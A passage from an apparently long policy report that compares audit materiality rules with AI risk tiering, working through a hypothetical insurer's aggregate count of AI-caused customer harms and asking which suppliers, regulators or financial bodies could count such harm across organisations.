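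Thompson also looked at clawbacks, which let a company recover managers' pay after a material restatement. The revisions in the study did not trigger them. Companies with clawbacks corrected 70.1% of their material errors by revision, compared with 26.8% at companies without them. Companies that adopt clawbacks may differ in other ways, but Thompson found a stronger effect where the chief executive had more incentive pay at stake. An error that raises managers' pay is more likely to be material under SAB 99, but those managers have a reason to call it immaterial.

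Some judgments may change only when someone new reviews them. The PCAOB (2025) reports that just under 30% of full restatements between 2005 and 2024 followed a change of auditor in the previous year, while about 11% of companies in the broader population change auditors in any year. The new auditors may have reopened errors that their predecessors had accepted, or companies with messy accounts may lose their auditors more often.

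### What companies told the SEC

Companies' explanations are usually private, but some become public when the SEC's staff ask about an error. Acito, Burks and Johnson (2019), in *The Materiality of Accounting Errors*, started with 2,748 corrections that companies had disclosed as immaterial between 2009 and 2015. The SEC had asked for an explanation in 116 cases, and the researchers could read the letters in 108.

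In half of the 76 explanations that compared the error with earnings, the company admitted to an error of at least 23.7% in the worst period, and in three-quarters it admitted to at least 7.9%. But the worst period was often a quarter or year with unusually low profit. When Acito and colleagues compared each error's cumulative effect with the company's average yearly earnings over three years, the median among the errors the SEC had asked about was 2.3%. The SEC tended to ask about larger errors, so these are not typical corrections.

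Many companies whose errors were a large percentage of profit said that profit had been abnormally low, which is a fair defense when true. The researchers checked 69 such claims and found 17% to 26% suspect, depending on which periods they used for comparison. In some of the suspect cases, the supposedly low figure was higher than the company's recent average. The SEC did not challenge any of the 69 claims.

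Only 52% of the companies discussed all nine factors from SAB 99, and 41% conceded that at least one applied. The most common concession, in 38 cases, was that the correct figure could have been measured precisely. Companies also left this factor out most often. In eight cases the error had increased managers' pay, and in three it had turned a loss into a profit or the reverse. The companies still concluded that the errors were immaterial. Some argued that share prices hadn't reacted, and ten pointed out that their auditor agreed.

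Auditors also seem to be more lenient about past years. In the wider data on corrections, errors exceeded 5% of earnings in 12.6% of corrections to current-year figures and in 25.9% of earlier years corrected by revision. Excluding years with low profits, the rates were 1.9% and 12.2%. A Big Four partner told the researchers that this leniency was real and attributed it to the SEC's wish for fewer formal restatements.

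SEC staff questioned the content of 17 of the 108 explanations and openly disagreed with seven. They were more likely to object when a company admitted that a SAB 99 factor applied. In one case, a company had counted restricted money, equal to 93% of its cash balance, as ordinary cash. The SEC asked it to warn investors and to label the accounts "restated". The company issued no warning and labelled them "revised", and the SEC took no further action.

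Acito and colleagues consider the SEC's deference defensible because the judgments are subjective and they found limited evidence of manipulation. For example, companies did not tend to leave their worst periods out of the letters. Companies usually disclosed the large percentages, and the main weakness the researchers found was in how companies explained them.

### Auditors and the people who read accounts

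To judge materiality, auditors have to predict what readers will consider important. *Comparing Auditors' and Users' Materiality Judgments*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, describes an experiment in which Marcus Doxey and Chez Sealy tested how well auditors do this. Users rated every kind of disclosure as more material than auditors did. The gap was wider for environmental, social and governance disclosures, such as a company's record on pollution, than for traditional financial ones.

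Auditors thought information in numbers was more material than information in words, but users did not. Both groups gave more weight to bad news than to good news, and they disagreed more about good news. Auditors also rated a disclosure as less material when it would get a limited review instead of a full audit. That is hard to defend, because the amount of work an auditor does doesn't affect how much a reader cares about the disclosure.

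Doxey and Sealy conclude that auditors may dismiss errors that matter to users. The ratings may overstate the problem, since participants give up nothing by calling a disclosure important. But that wouldn't explain why the gap between auditors and users is wider for environmental and social matters, where auditors seem to know less about what users want.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

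One possible remedy is to remind auditors to think like investors. *Motivated Perspective Taking* (Altiero, Kang and Peecher, 2022) tested this in two experiments with audit seniors, who run an audit's daily work. The seniors decided how much correction to require for errors that an audit had already found. Some were first prompted to take an investor's perspective. Each senior saw errors that would break a favourable trend in profit if corrected and errors that would not.

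In the first experiment, the errors were just below the tolerable limit. Seniors who received the prompt judged an error less likely to be material than seniors who did not, but only when the error did not break the trend. In the second experiment, some errors were well above the limit. The prompt made seniors more lenient about errors that were both well above the limit and broke the trend, which were the ones that most needed correcting.

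The researchers had predicted that imagining an investor would backfire. Auditors often prefer, perhaps without noticing, the conclusion management wants, and the exercise gives them new arguments for it, such as "an investor would look past this." They use those arguments most when the case for correcting the error is strong, because that is when they need them.

An earlier conference paper, *The Investor Perspective and its Influence on Auditor Materiality Judgments*, reported a more favourable result. Auditors did little investor-minded thinking on their own, and a prompt helped them tell more material adjustments from less material ones. The findings may be compatible, because in the first of the 2022 experiments the prompt also widened the difference in how auditors judged errors that broke the trend and errors that didn't, which could look like better judgment. The harm became clear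 only when the errors were larger.

Another possible remedy is to publish the auditor's limit, as British audit reports do, so that investors can object if it is too high. The CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, argues in *Materiality Investor Perspectives* that users can't give feedback on limits they haven't been told. But the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Materiality Disclosures and Their Effect on Investors’ Decisions* describes an experiment with 246 American and British professional investors in which disclosing the limit had no effect on decisions to increase or reduce an investment. There was some evidence that investors responded differently to limits of 4% and 10% of pre-tax income, but in the opposite direction from what audit theory predicts. Christensen, Eilifsen and colleagues (2020) report that the investors did not consistently connect the limit with how much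 work the auditor had done.

Doxey and Sealy also found that numbers and bad news each narrowed the gap between auditors and users for traditional financial disclosures, but not for environmental and social ones. This bears on the idea of asking companies for more of both.

There is also support for more precise guidance, but the evidence is less direct. *Effects of qualitative factors and auditors' personal characteristics on materiality judgments* (Hegazy and Salama, 2022) used a questionnaire and experimental cases, and found that qualitative factors strongly influenced auditors. It concludes that more explicit or standardised guidelines would make judgments more uniform. But the study was designed to test whether auditors' personal characteristics affected their use of the factors, and it found no significant differences. More uniform judgments could also all be too lenient. SAB 99 already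 gives companies nine explicit factors, and Munter complained that companies had learned to use them in reverse, to argue that large errors were immaterial.

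## How could one organisation test its minor AI uses as a group?

An organisation could test its low-tier AI uses as a group with a procedure borrowed mostly from auditors, but it would find very few examples of this in AI to copy. No organisation appears to have published the total harm from its minor AI uses. The closest work is in banking, where firms have tried to combine the risks of their statistical models.

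### Existing practice

Singapore has come closest to setting an expectation that organisations assess their minor AI uses as a group. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*, a law firm's summary, guidelines proposed by the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) in 2025 would ask financial institutions to periodically review "aggregate risks across all AI use cases, systems and models". This includes low-tier uses, but a review need not add the risks into a total, and the summary doesn't mention a method.

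Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) reports that MAS issued the final guidelines in October 2026 for all financial institutions and all AI technologies. The requirements on oversight and risk systems start in October 2027 and those on life-cycle controls in October 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. The draft included the aggregate review among the life-cycle controls. If MAS kept it there, institutions have until October 2028 to start the review.

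The Bank of England's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023) states that aggregate model risk rises as models become more numerous and inter-related and as their data sources become more connected. Banks should therefore keep an inventory that helps them see which models depend on one another. The principles don't apply to insurers.

Under *Guideline E-23*, from Canada's financial regulator OSFI, an institution can leave models with negligible risk out of its inventory if it has a robust process for approving and tracking the exemptions. It needs to record only a few basics for each exempt model, such as the name, the rating, the owner, and whether the model came from a vendor. Only models in the inventory need the longer record, which includes dependencies and data sources. An institution could therefore follow the guideline fully and still have no way to look up which of its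 exempt models share a data source. The guideline also has no test of the exempt models as a group.

According to the letter that accompanied OSFI's *Guideline E-23*, some institutions asked whether uses such as summarising documents or writing marketing emails with ChatGPT could be exempt from the requirements for high-risk models. OSFI left each institution to judge how to rate such uses.

*Can Aggregated Model Risk Be Larger Than the Sum of Individual Models*, a 2020 paper from the consultancy Guidehouse, describes two basic methods for combining model risk and a hybrid. The first is to collect a bank's past losses from model errors and project future losses from their frequency and size. But most banks have few recorded losses, and the projection is itself a model that could be wrong. The second is to score every model for complexity, impact and links to other models, weight the scores,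 and convert them into an estimated loss. This is easier, but the weights are subjective. Guidehouse found that few institutions assessed the risk across their whole model inventories.

Risk scores are also hard to add up because uses with very different chances of failure can get the same likelihood score. In the UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), a team scores each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact, then multiplies the two. The lowest likelihood score covers anything under 5%, so a use with a 4% chance of a serious failure gets the same likelihood score as one with a 0.1% chance. Across 60 independent uses, the chance of at least one serious failure is 91% if each has a 4% chance, but 6% if each has a 0.1% chance.

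Tiers are also relative. Kiritz, Ravitz and Levonian report in *Model risk tiering* that financial firms generally rate a model by comparing it with the others in their inventory. If every model became twice as harmful, a purely relative scheme would leave each one in its old tier, because their order would not change. Kiritz and colleagues, writing while the 2011 US guidance was in force, describe attempts to quantify risk consistently across an inventory as "at various stages of maturity".

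The pandemic gave banks a reason to keep looking for ways to aggregate model risk. *Covid chaos spurs on search for model risk aggregation*, an article on Risk.net, reports that many models failed at once because the shutdown and recovery fell outside what most of them assumed. It adds that analysing models in clusters is easier than forming a view of the whole bank.

An organisation that copies the auditors can avoid some of these difficulties by counting mistakes instead of adding scores.

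### Setting the limit

A hypothetical insurer has 400,000 customers and 60 low-tier AI uses that affect them, including sorting claims documents, translating letters, and summarising phone calls.

Its staff define a serious wrong outcome as a case in which a customer loses money, cover or a right of appeal because of a tool's mistake. If the sorting tool files a medical report under the wrong claim and the insurer then refuses the correct claim for lack of evidence, that counts. An email that reaches the wrong department counts only if it leads to such a loss. The definition gives staff numbers they can add together, but it ignores mere annoyances and treats a £200 loss and a £20,000 loss alike, which is a real weakness.

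The insurer sets a limit of 500 serious wrong outcomes a year across all its low-tier uses, or one for every 800 customers. It also sets a lower working limit of 350, which plays the role of performance materiality in an audit. The difference of 150 allows for mistakes that the checkers miss and for tools that nobody counted.

No formula gives the figure of 500. The committee would adapt the auditors' test and ask at what total a reasonable customer or regulator would probably judge the insurer differently. It would help to ask some customers or their advocates too, because auditors can underestimate what readers of accounts care about.

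A board committee should set the limit before the year's count begins. A head of operations who already knows the count is 550 can easily think of reasons for a limit of 600. Under the British principles for banks, the board sets the appetite for model risk, and the UK government toolkit recommends that a department's board approve its appetite for AI risk. The committee could lower the limit during the year, but should raise it only for the following year.

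### Counting the mistakes

Staff check a random half of the cases that the tools handled during the year and find 240 serious wrong outcomes. No tool accounts for more than 30, so each use passes on its own. The raw total also passes, even against the working limit of 350. An insurer that stopped here would tell its board that the tools' combined risk was acceptable.

But nobody has looked at the other half of the cases. Projecting the result onto all of them gives

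240 ÷ 0.5 = 480

which is over the working limit, though still under 500. Because the checkers chose cases at random, chance alone could put the true number anywhere from about 440 to 520. If they also failed to spot one wrong outcome in ten, the estimate rises to 533.

An insurer that checks a larger share of cases for some tools than for others has to scale each tool's count of wrong outcomes to its full caseload before adding the counts. A tool with 5 wrong outcomes in a tenth of its cases contributes 50 to the total, while one with 30 in a complete check contributes 30, so ranking the two by raw count would put them in the wrong order.

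Some old mistakes are also still doing damage. Earlier reviews found 70 wrong outcomes that nobody put right. A customer whose claims history a tool misread two years ago, for example, may still be paying a higher premium because of it. Following the SEC staff's rule for errors that last, the insurer keeps two counts and applies the limit of 500 to each:

- Wrong outcomes caused this year: 480.
- Wrong outcomes still standing at the end of the year: 480 + 70 = 550, if nobody has yet corrected any.

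The insurer is now over its limit. Correcting the 310 cases it knows about would reduce the number still uncorrected to about 240, none of which anyone has found. Correction doesn't reduce the number caused this year, and it shouldn't, because a customer who drove without insurance for three months was at risk during that time even if the insurer later restored the policy.

### The uses nobody listed

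The insurer also left 300 AI uses out of its inventory because staff judged that each would cause at most 2 serious wrong outcomes a year. Even if they were right about every use, the 300 together could cause up to 600 such outcomes a year, which is more than the whole limit.

Auditors may leave out only errors that would be immaterial even in combination. If the insurer kept its entire margin of 150 for these uses, each could cause an average of one wrong outcome every two years. Lowering the cutoff wouldn't help much, because nobody can tell in advance whether a tool will cause one serious mistake every year or every two years.

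Sampling would help more. Staff choose 30 of the 300 uses at random and check a full year of their cases. They find 9 wrong outcomes, which implies about 90 across all 300, with a plausible range from 40 to 170. That is far below the ceiling of 600, so most of the fear about these uses was unjustified. It is still enough to push the number caused this year over the limit:

| Step | Caused this year | Still standing, before corrections |
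|---|---|---|
| Mistakes found in the 60 uses | 240 | 240 |
| Projected onto all their cases | 480 | 480 |
| Old mistakes added | 480 | 550 |
| Unlisted uses at their ceiling | up to 1,080 | up to 1,150 |
| Unlisted uses estimated from the sample | about 570 | about 640 |

To draw that sample, the insurer needs a basic list of the 300 uses. OSFI's minimum record would be enough if it also included the underlying model that each tool runs on.

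### Regrouping by cause and by customer

The insurer knows it has too many mistakes but not yet which ones to tackle. No department has many, so sorting them by department would probably not help. Staff try grouping them in two other ways.

They first sort the tools by what each depends on, and find that 45 of the 60 run on one supplier's model. If mistakes are spread evenly across the tools, those 45 cause about 360 of the projected 480, which alone exceeds the working limit. A model update that doubled their error rate would add about 360 more. The insurer could reasonably classify the 45 as a single use, and putting that use in the lowest tier would be hard to justify.

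Finding such a cluster takes some effort, because the 45 tools may have come from 20 vendors that all built on the same model. Canadian institutions asked OSFI how to handle these "fourth-party" models. OSFI wrote no specific rule, but it expects a review of a vendor's model to include any models that feed into it. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that institutions in Singapore are accountable for the AI in their services even when someone else developed or operates it, so an insurer there could not leave the search for shared models to its vendors.

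Staff then sort the mistakes by who suffered them. Half fall on customers with limited English. If these customers are 8% of the total, the rates look like this:

| Customers | Number | Projected wrong outcomes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With limited English | 32,000 | 240 | 1 in 133 |
| All others | 368,000 | 240 | 1 in 1,533 |

A customer with limited English is more than eleven times as likely to suffer a serious mistake. If each tool made only a few such mistakes, someone reviewing each tool's file separately would not see this pattern. The mistakes may also share a cause. If the transcription tool mistranscribes accented speech, the tool that summarises calls may repeat the error, and the tool that drafts letters may base a letter on it. Three entries on the list would then be one fault, and a bilingual employee checking the transcripts might remove most of it.

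This grouping would matter even if the insurer were under its limit. A total of 300, with 240 of them in one small group, would be within both limits and could still be discriminatory.

### Questions other than size

The insurer can adapt most of the auditors' qualitative factors, though not all of them have a good counterpart.

| Factor in accounting | Question about an AI use | Counterpart |
|---|---|---|
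| The error hides a breach of a regulation or contract | Do the mistakes make the insurer miss a duty, such as a notice period? | Good |
| It raises managers' pay | Does anyone earn a bonus from the tool's speed or savings? | Good |
| It affects a part of the business that management calls important | Do the mistakes fall on customers the insurer has promised to protect? | Good |
| Accountants can measure the correct figure precisely | Can staff say for certain that the outcome was wrong? | Good |
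| Management made the error on purpose | Did somebody know about the fault and leave it because it saved money? | Good |
| It conceals an unlawful act | Do the mistakes together amount to unlawful treatment of a group? | Partial, since nobody need be concealing anything |
| It hides a change in the trend of profit | Does the tool distort the records that would reveal a problem, such as complaints? | Partial |
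| It turns a loss into a profit | A mistake can turn one customer's "yes" into a "no", but the total has no line like zero profit | None for the total |
| It lets the company meet analysts' forecasts | Nobody publishes forecasts of a tool's mistakes | None |

The row on trends is easy to overlook. A low-tier tool that sorts incoming mail and files one complaint in ten as a general enquiry may cause no serious wrong outcome itself, but it makes every other tool look better than it is because fewer complaints are counted.

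For AI, it also matters whether the customer can tell that something went wrong and whether anyone can undo it. Neither question has a close equivalent on the auditors' lists. A customer who gets a letter in the wrong language will probably ring up, but one whose premium is 6% too high because of a misread document may never know.

The factors can make even a small number of wrong outcomes serious. Suppose the translation tool caused only 4 of them, but each time it gave the wrong deadline in a cancellation warning, so the customer lost cover without proper notice. The insurer should fix that tool whatever the total is. But it should not use the factors to argue that 570 is acceptable because none of the customers was vulnerable. Similarly, at some financial firms, according to Kiritz and colleagues, the head of model risk can move a model to a higher tier than the scoring tool assigned,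 but not to a lower one.

### Deciding which faults to leave

When many small errors add up to a material total, nobody can say which one has to be corrected. The insurer can decide in advance by ranking the possible fixes, using staff estimates of how many wrong outcomes each would prevent in a year and what it would cost. It then makes the fixes in that order until the projected total is below 350.

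In the example, a bilingual check on transcripts might cost £60,000 a year and prevent 180 wrong outcomes, at about £333 each. Repairing the document sorter might cost £20,000 and prevent 50, at £400 each. Together they would reduce wrong outcomes from 570 to 340 a year. The insurer could then leave the remaining faults alone for now, except any that are cheap to fix or that fail one of the qualitative questions.

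Somebody has to sign each decision to leave a fault uncorrected. Under the Canadian guideline, a model's own risk rating determines how senior the person approving it must be. For minor uses taken together, that rule has a gap, since every fault is small and 60 junior managers could each approve one. The insurer's rule should depend on the total:

| Projected total | Who may leave a fault uncorrected |
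|---|---|
| Below 350 | The manager above the tool's owner |
| 350 to 500 | The risk committee |
| Above 500 | The board committee, and only with a dated plan to get below 350 |

The people signing shouldn't benefit from the tool, and the insurer shouldn't choose them for seniority alone, since audit partners can be more lenient than their juniors. The Federal Reserve guidance has a better standard. Under it, people who challenge a model need the expertise to judge it, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get something changed.

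Each decision to leave a fault uncorrected should also expire after a year, so that nobody renews it out of habit. A fault that comes back for a third year should go to the board committee, whatever the total is.

Some of the other mistakes auditors are known to make come partly from paperwork, and the insurer can design its forms to prevent them. The main form should calculate the projection automatically, show the raw count in smaller type, and give both the mistakes caused this year and those still uncorrected. There should be no box for subtracting a tool's benefits. A tool's owner who wants to call a mistake a one-off should have to name the feature that caused it and report a search for other cases with that feature.

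Reminding reviewers to think like a customer probably wouldn't help much, since a similar prompt backfired with audit seniors. Putting someone who represents customers on the committee is more likely to work, though it would be less convenient.

### When a use should change tier

The Canadian guideline has institutions reconsider a rating when something changes, such as a drop in performance or a material change in a model's use, data or infrastructure. The insurer could make these triggers specific enough that nobody has to exercise judgment to notice them:

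- The tool's monthly volume doubles.
- The supplier replaces the underlying model.
- Staff start using the tool for a purpose that nobody approved.
- A person who used to check its output stops doing so.
- Its projected mistakes exceed its share of the working limit.

For the last of these, the insurer divides the 350 among the tools in proportion to the number of cases each handles, so a tool with a tenth of the cases gets 35.

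To use the trigger about checking, the insurer first needs to know which uses are low-tier only because somebody is checking them. Most firms rate a model's inherent risk, before any controls, because a rating that gives credit for controls can keep reversing. Good checking lowers the tier, the lower tier leads to less checking, and the next rating has to go up again. MAS's draft would have institutions assess each use before and after controls. If the insurer does that, a gap between the two ratings will show which uses depend on checking for their low tier.

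A trigger should start a new assessment, not automatically change the tool's tier. Kiritz and colleagues warn that frequent tier changes undermine acceptance of the whole system, because an upgrade creates work for a tool's owner and a downgrade makes earlier work look wasted.

When the total is too high, it may make more sense to upgrade the cluster of 45 as one item and review the supplier's model once than to upgrade tools individually. Moving all 60 tools into the next tier would require 60 full reviews, of which perhaps 50 would find nothing that the group test had missed.

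### Cost and false alarms

All this checking takes a lot of staff time. If the 60 tools handle 100,000 cases a year that could go seriously wrong, and each check takes six minutes, checking half of those cases takes 5,000 hours a year, the work of about three full-time employees. Estimating how much depends on each tool also takes work. The consulting firm CRA (2026) expects many American banks to need significant effort just to quantify their models' exposure under the new guidance. It advises focusing board reports on material models while keeping aggregate risk in view.

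The insurer could start by checking a tenth of the cases, which takes 1,000 hours. If the true total were 200, the projection would probably fall between about 120 and 280, well below the working limit, and staff could stop. If the true total were 480, the projection would probably fall between about 350 and 610. That range is too wide to show whether the total is above or below 500, so only then would the insurer do the larger check.

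Smaller samples also produce more false alarms. If the true total were 450, checking one case in ten would give a projection above 500 about one time in five, while checking half the cases would do so less than one time in a hundred. A false alarm at the first stage only means that the organisation has to do the larger check, which seems tolerable.

Regrouping the mistakes can also raise false alarms in a less obvious way. If staff compare 20 groups of customers, and each comparison has a 5% chance of showing a difference that isn't real, the chance of at least one such result is about 64%. The insurer should choose the important groups in advance and confirm any surprise on fresh cases before acting on it. A rate eleven times as high, based on 120 mistakes in the sample, is not a chance result of this kind.

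A more basic objection is that employees made mistakes before the insurer had AI. If they used to cause 900 serious wrong outcomes a year in the same work, a total of 570 is an improvement, and it would be foolish to switch the tools off for breaching a limit that employees would have breached by more. The comparison should therefore affect what the insurer does next, but it shouldn't change the count. Most of the customers harmed now would not have been harmed before, and a fault that £20,000 would fix is worth fixing either way.

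The consulting firm KPMG argues in *How AI is changing model risk management* that treating every AI use as a model "over-governs, inflates cost, and creates bottlenecks". Kiritz and colleagues provide some evidence for this, describing an institution that validated every model to a single high standard. The work overwhelmed its validation staff and held up the business, and the authors suspect that employees responded by not reporting low-risk models. If a group test became too burdensome, employees could likewise leave minor uses off the list, which the insurer needs to be complete. This is one reason to test samples of cases across many tools, which requires little work from any one tool's owner.

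### A lighter version

The number of tools varies widely between organisations, even in banking. Moody's *The evolving model risk management landscape in banking* reports that many banks have fewer than 50 models, while about a fifth of commercial banks have more than 1,000. The British principles let banks with fewer or simpler models use much simpler criteria for sorting them, and the same allowance makes sense when testing minor AI uses as a group.

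An insurance broker with eight employees and a dozen AI tools could test them as a group without a risk committee. It could keep one page listing each tool, the underlying model, the number of cases a month, and the person who would notice a mistake. Once a quarter, somebody who doesn't use the tools would check 75 randomly chosen cases. At the start of the year, the owner would decide how many serious mistakes would be too many and tell someone outside the firm, such as its accountant, that limit.

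If the broker handles 6,000 cases a year and finds no errors in the 300 it checks, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%, or 60 customers. To rule out errors affecting more than 20 customers, it would have to check about 900 cases, which few firms of that size will do. The broker might do better to spend that time checking the model most of its tools depend on and ringing a few customers whose letters the tools wrote.

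## Where does the comparison with accounting fail, and who could count harm across organisations?

The comparison between auditing and AI risk tiers is weakest when harm builds up across organisations, because that harm, unlike a company's accounts, has no one responsible for it. The comparison also has four lesser weaknesses, but an organisation can work around most of them by itself.

### A common unit

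Every error in a set of accounts is an amount of money, so an auditor can add the error in an invoice to the error in a warranty estimate. A faulty translation tool might cause one person to lose an afternoon and another to lose a residence permit, and there is no common unit for adding those harms. Fry, drawing on Julia Black, gives the example of a regulator that has to rank a loss of biodiversity against poverty. Both are clearly bad, but they can't be measured in the same unit, and the officials may fall back on their own perceptions of risk.

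The best reply is to keep several totals, such as one for lost permits and one for wasted hours. Auditors also work with several totals, and they use qualitative factors because money doesn't settle everything for them either. But an organisation could stay under every limit and still do a lot of harm, so somebody has to look at the totals together.

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, suggest a different unit, the probability of failure. They observe that no major AI framework defines acceptable risk in measurable terms, whereas aviation standards allow a critical function such as flight control to fail no more than once in a billion hours. They want a public authority to set an acceptable failure probability for an AI system, and a statistical test to check whether the system meets it.

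This would make different tools easier to compare, but it limits the risk of each use and not the total. A tool certified at one serious failure in 10,000 runs would cause 20 failures a year at 200,000 runs and 20,000 at 200 million. To cap the total at *L* failures a year, the authority would have to let the permitted rate fall as the number of runs, *v*, rises:

permitted failure rate = L ÷ v

With a cap of 500 and 200 million runs, the tool could fail only 2.5 times in a million.

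### Books that check themselves

Bookkeepers enter each transaction twice. If a company buys a laptop for $2,000, they add $2,000 to equipment and subtract $2,000 from cash. If someone forgets one of the entries, the books don't balance. An AI inventory has one entry per tool, so if someone leaves out a tool, nothing in the inventory shows that it's missing.

But double entry doesn't reveal a purchase that the bookkeeper leaves out entirely, because the books still balance. The auditor has to find the omission from outside evidence such as a bank statement. An organisation can check its AI inventory in the same way, against supplier invoices, login records and software licences. In the essay for the Systemic Risk Centre, Hsu notes that banks govern models, software and bought-in services through three separate processes, and that a chatbot has features of all three. This arrangement is untidy,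 but it may give a bank three partial lists to compare.

Two lists can even give an estimate of what is on neither, by a method that biologists use to count fish. Suppose the inventory has 60 tools, the invoices reveal 50, and 30 are on both lists. The invoices caught half of the inventory, so if they catch half of all tools, the total is

60 × 50 ÷ 30 = 100

The two lists together contain 80 different tools, which leaves about 20 unrecorded. The method assumes that being on one list doesn't affect a tool's chance of being on the other. A free chatbot on an employee's own phone would probably be missing from both, so the true number is likely higher.

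### People who never see the assessment

Materiality depends on what a reasonable reader would want to know, and the readers of accounts are easy to identify. Shareholders receive the accounts and can sell their shares, vote or sue. Someone whose job application an AI tool garbled may not know the tool exists and will almost certainly never see its risk assessment.

People may not know that an AI system has harmed them, which *Beyond the individual* (Smuha, 2021) calls the knowledge gap problem. The paper also describes a "threshold problem", in which people who discover the harm may find it too small to be worth the cost of a legal challenge. An organisation that sets a generous limit for its minor AI uses can therefore expect few complaints from the people it affects.

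But investors may not push back much either, since disclosing the auditor's limit didn't affect professional investors' decisions in the experiment described earlier. They depend heavily on auditors and regulators to act for them, and a legislature could appoint similar representatives for people affected by AI. Smuha points to EU environmental law, which lets anyone request environmental information from a public authority, comment on certain decisions and challenge some of them in court without proving personal harm.

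The final AI Act goes a little further in this direction than the 2021 proposal that Smuha criticised. Anyone with grounds to think that somebody has broken the Act can now complain to a market surveillance authority. This doesn't help much with low-tier uses, because the Act attaches few duties to them.

### Weighing benefits against harms

Auditors restrict netting because accounts are supposed to show readers what happened. A policymaker has to decide whether a practice should continue, and it would be odd to do that without considering its benefits. Anyone who adds up small harms should be willing to add up small benefits too. For example, an email tool that saves 30 seconds on each of 200 million messages saves about 1.7 million hours in total.

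Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) defend this kind of weighing in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*. The European Commission's first draft required providers of high-risk systems to reduce risks "as far as possible", with no mention of cost. The researchers thought this unworkable, partly because of experience with medical devices. When the Commission insisted that device manufacturers reduce risks without regard to economics, some consultants advised clients to put their economic analysis in a separate document. The researchers preferred the European Parliament's amendments, which allowed reasonable limits on risk reduction but made the judgment about costs and benefits more open.

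On this point the accounting rule shouldn't carry over to the final decision, but it should still apply to the count. A policymaker can't weigh 40 lost insurance policies against faster service for 10,000 customers if a risk team has already subtracted one from the other. The policymaker should also say who gains and who loses. The 40 people who lost their insurance get nothing from other people's faster service, and may have a good claim to compensation even if the tool is worth keeping.

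### Harm without an owner

A group auditor can ask each subsidiary for its figures because one parent company controls them all. The auditor also has one limit for the group and one set of accounts to give an opinion on. If 2,000 unrelated organisations each cause a little harm, nobody can demand all their figures, nobody has set a limit for the total, and no document reports it.

Smuha calls this a problem of many hands and finds it at three levels: the components of an AI system, the people inside an organisation, and the network of organisations that use the system. Smuha thinks finding the cause of harm in such a network can be virtually impossible, especially as there may be no single cause. That seems right for harms such as political polarisation, but too pessimistic when the organisations share a model.

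Suppose 2,000 organisations use tools built on the same document-reading model. Each puts 10,000 letters a year through its tool, which misreads a deadline in 15 of them. That is 30,000 missed deadlines in total. An organisation that checks 200 of its letters has about a 74% chance of finding no mistakes at all, and one that finds a mistake will probably put it down to bad luck. If 600 of the organisations are financial firms, the possible counters would see different parts of the problem:

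| Who counts | What they could see | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation | Its own 15 mistakes, if it checked every letter | The other 29,985 |
| The model's supplier | Up to 20 million runs, and the model's known faults | What happened to the people who wrote the letters |
| A financial regulator | About 9,000 mistakes at 600 firms | Hospitals, landlords and most employers |
| A financial stability body | How many financial firms depend on the model | Mistakes too small to threaten a firm or a market |
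| EU authorities | Registered systems, serious incidents and the largest models | Minor mistakes by tools that nobody has to register |

### Suppliers

The supplier is in the best position to connect mistakes that look unrelated. If three of its 2,000 customers report misread deadlines, each may think its case is a one-off, but the supplier can test the model on similar letters and find out whether all its customers are affected. It also knows how often the model runs and when it last changed.

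The AI supplier usually doesn't know how much harm a mistake caused. Contracts or privacy law may prevent it from reading customers' letters, and if it sells through 20 software vendors, it may not know the names of the 2,000 organisations using its system. It also has a commercial reason not to investigate closely, since a total of 30,000 mistakes would be bad publicity.

Accountants have a partial solution for shared suppliers. When many companies use the same payroll provider, one auditor can examine the provider's controls and write a report that the companies' own auditors use. An AI supplier could commission a similar examination and send every customer the results and a notice of each confirmed fault. Customers would then know what to look for, but someone would still have to collect their findings.

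### Regulators of one industry

Unlike a supplier, a regulator can often require firms to answer questions. British authorities have already asked financial firms how many AI uses they have and how material each one is. To estimate harm, the authorities could also ask for a small sample of checked cases.

In the example, the regulator could pick 100 of its 600 firms at random and have each check 200 letters, which would take a firm about 20 hours at six minutes a letter. Most of the firms would find no mistakes, and none could estimate the total across all 600 firms from its own sample. Together, though, they would check 20,000 letters and would expect to find about 30 mistakes. At that rate, the 6 million letters that the 600 firms handle each year would contain about 9,000 mistakes, with a plausible range from about 6,000 to 13,000 if the mistakes are spread fairly evenly.

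The regulator would miss the 1,400 organisations outside finance. Other regulators could run the same exercise, but their results could be added together only if they all defined a mistake in the same way. Even within finance, inconsistent definitions and reporting requirements have left gaps in the data that financial authorities hold on AI, according to Central Banking's *FSB urges tighter oversight of AI adoption in finance*.

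### Financial stability bodies

That finding comes from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities and was set up by the G20 after the 2008 crisis. *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) examines how FSB members track AI and suggests indicators they could use. Some indicators measure AI adoption directly and others are proxies, according to the FSB's (2025) announcement of the report. A case study of firms' reliance on a few AI suppliers considers how critical the suppliers are, how concentrated the market is, and how easily a firm could replace one.

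If 600 firms depend on one model and have no substitute, a single fault could affect them all, so an authority should know about that dependence before the model fails. But Insurance Journal's *AI's Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025) reported that financial authorities were still at an "early stage" of tracking such risks. Dependence on suppliers and correlations between markets were particularly hard to monitor because data were limited and firms and suppliers were not transparent enough.

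The concern has grown since. In *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*, Bailey (2026) warned ministers about the risks of the most advanced AI. According to Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*, Bailey called on financial institutions and technology providers to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies". Bailey was writing mainly about cyber attacks, but an ordinary fault would also spread through a shared dependency.

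According to Lai's *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption* (2026), the FSB published 12 sound practices for adopting AI in October 2026. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes them as a framework to help financial institutions strengthen their governance of AI. Better governance at each firm would reduce mistakes, but it wouldn't give anyone a count of them across firms.

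The FSB also has no reason to count 9,000 missed deadlines, which could be miserable for the people concerned without endangering a single bank. Its decisions don't bind its members, so it can only suggest a common definition.

### The European Union

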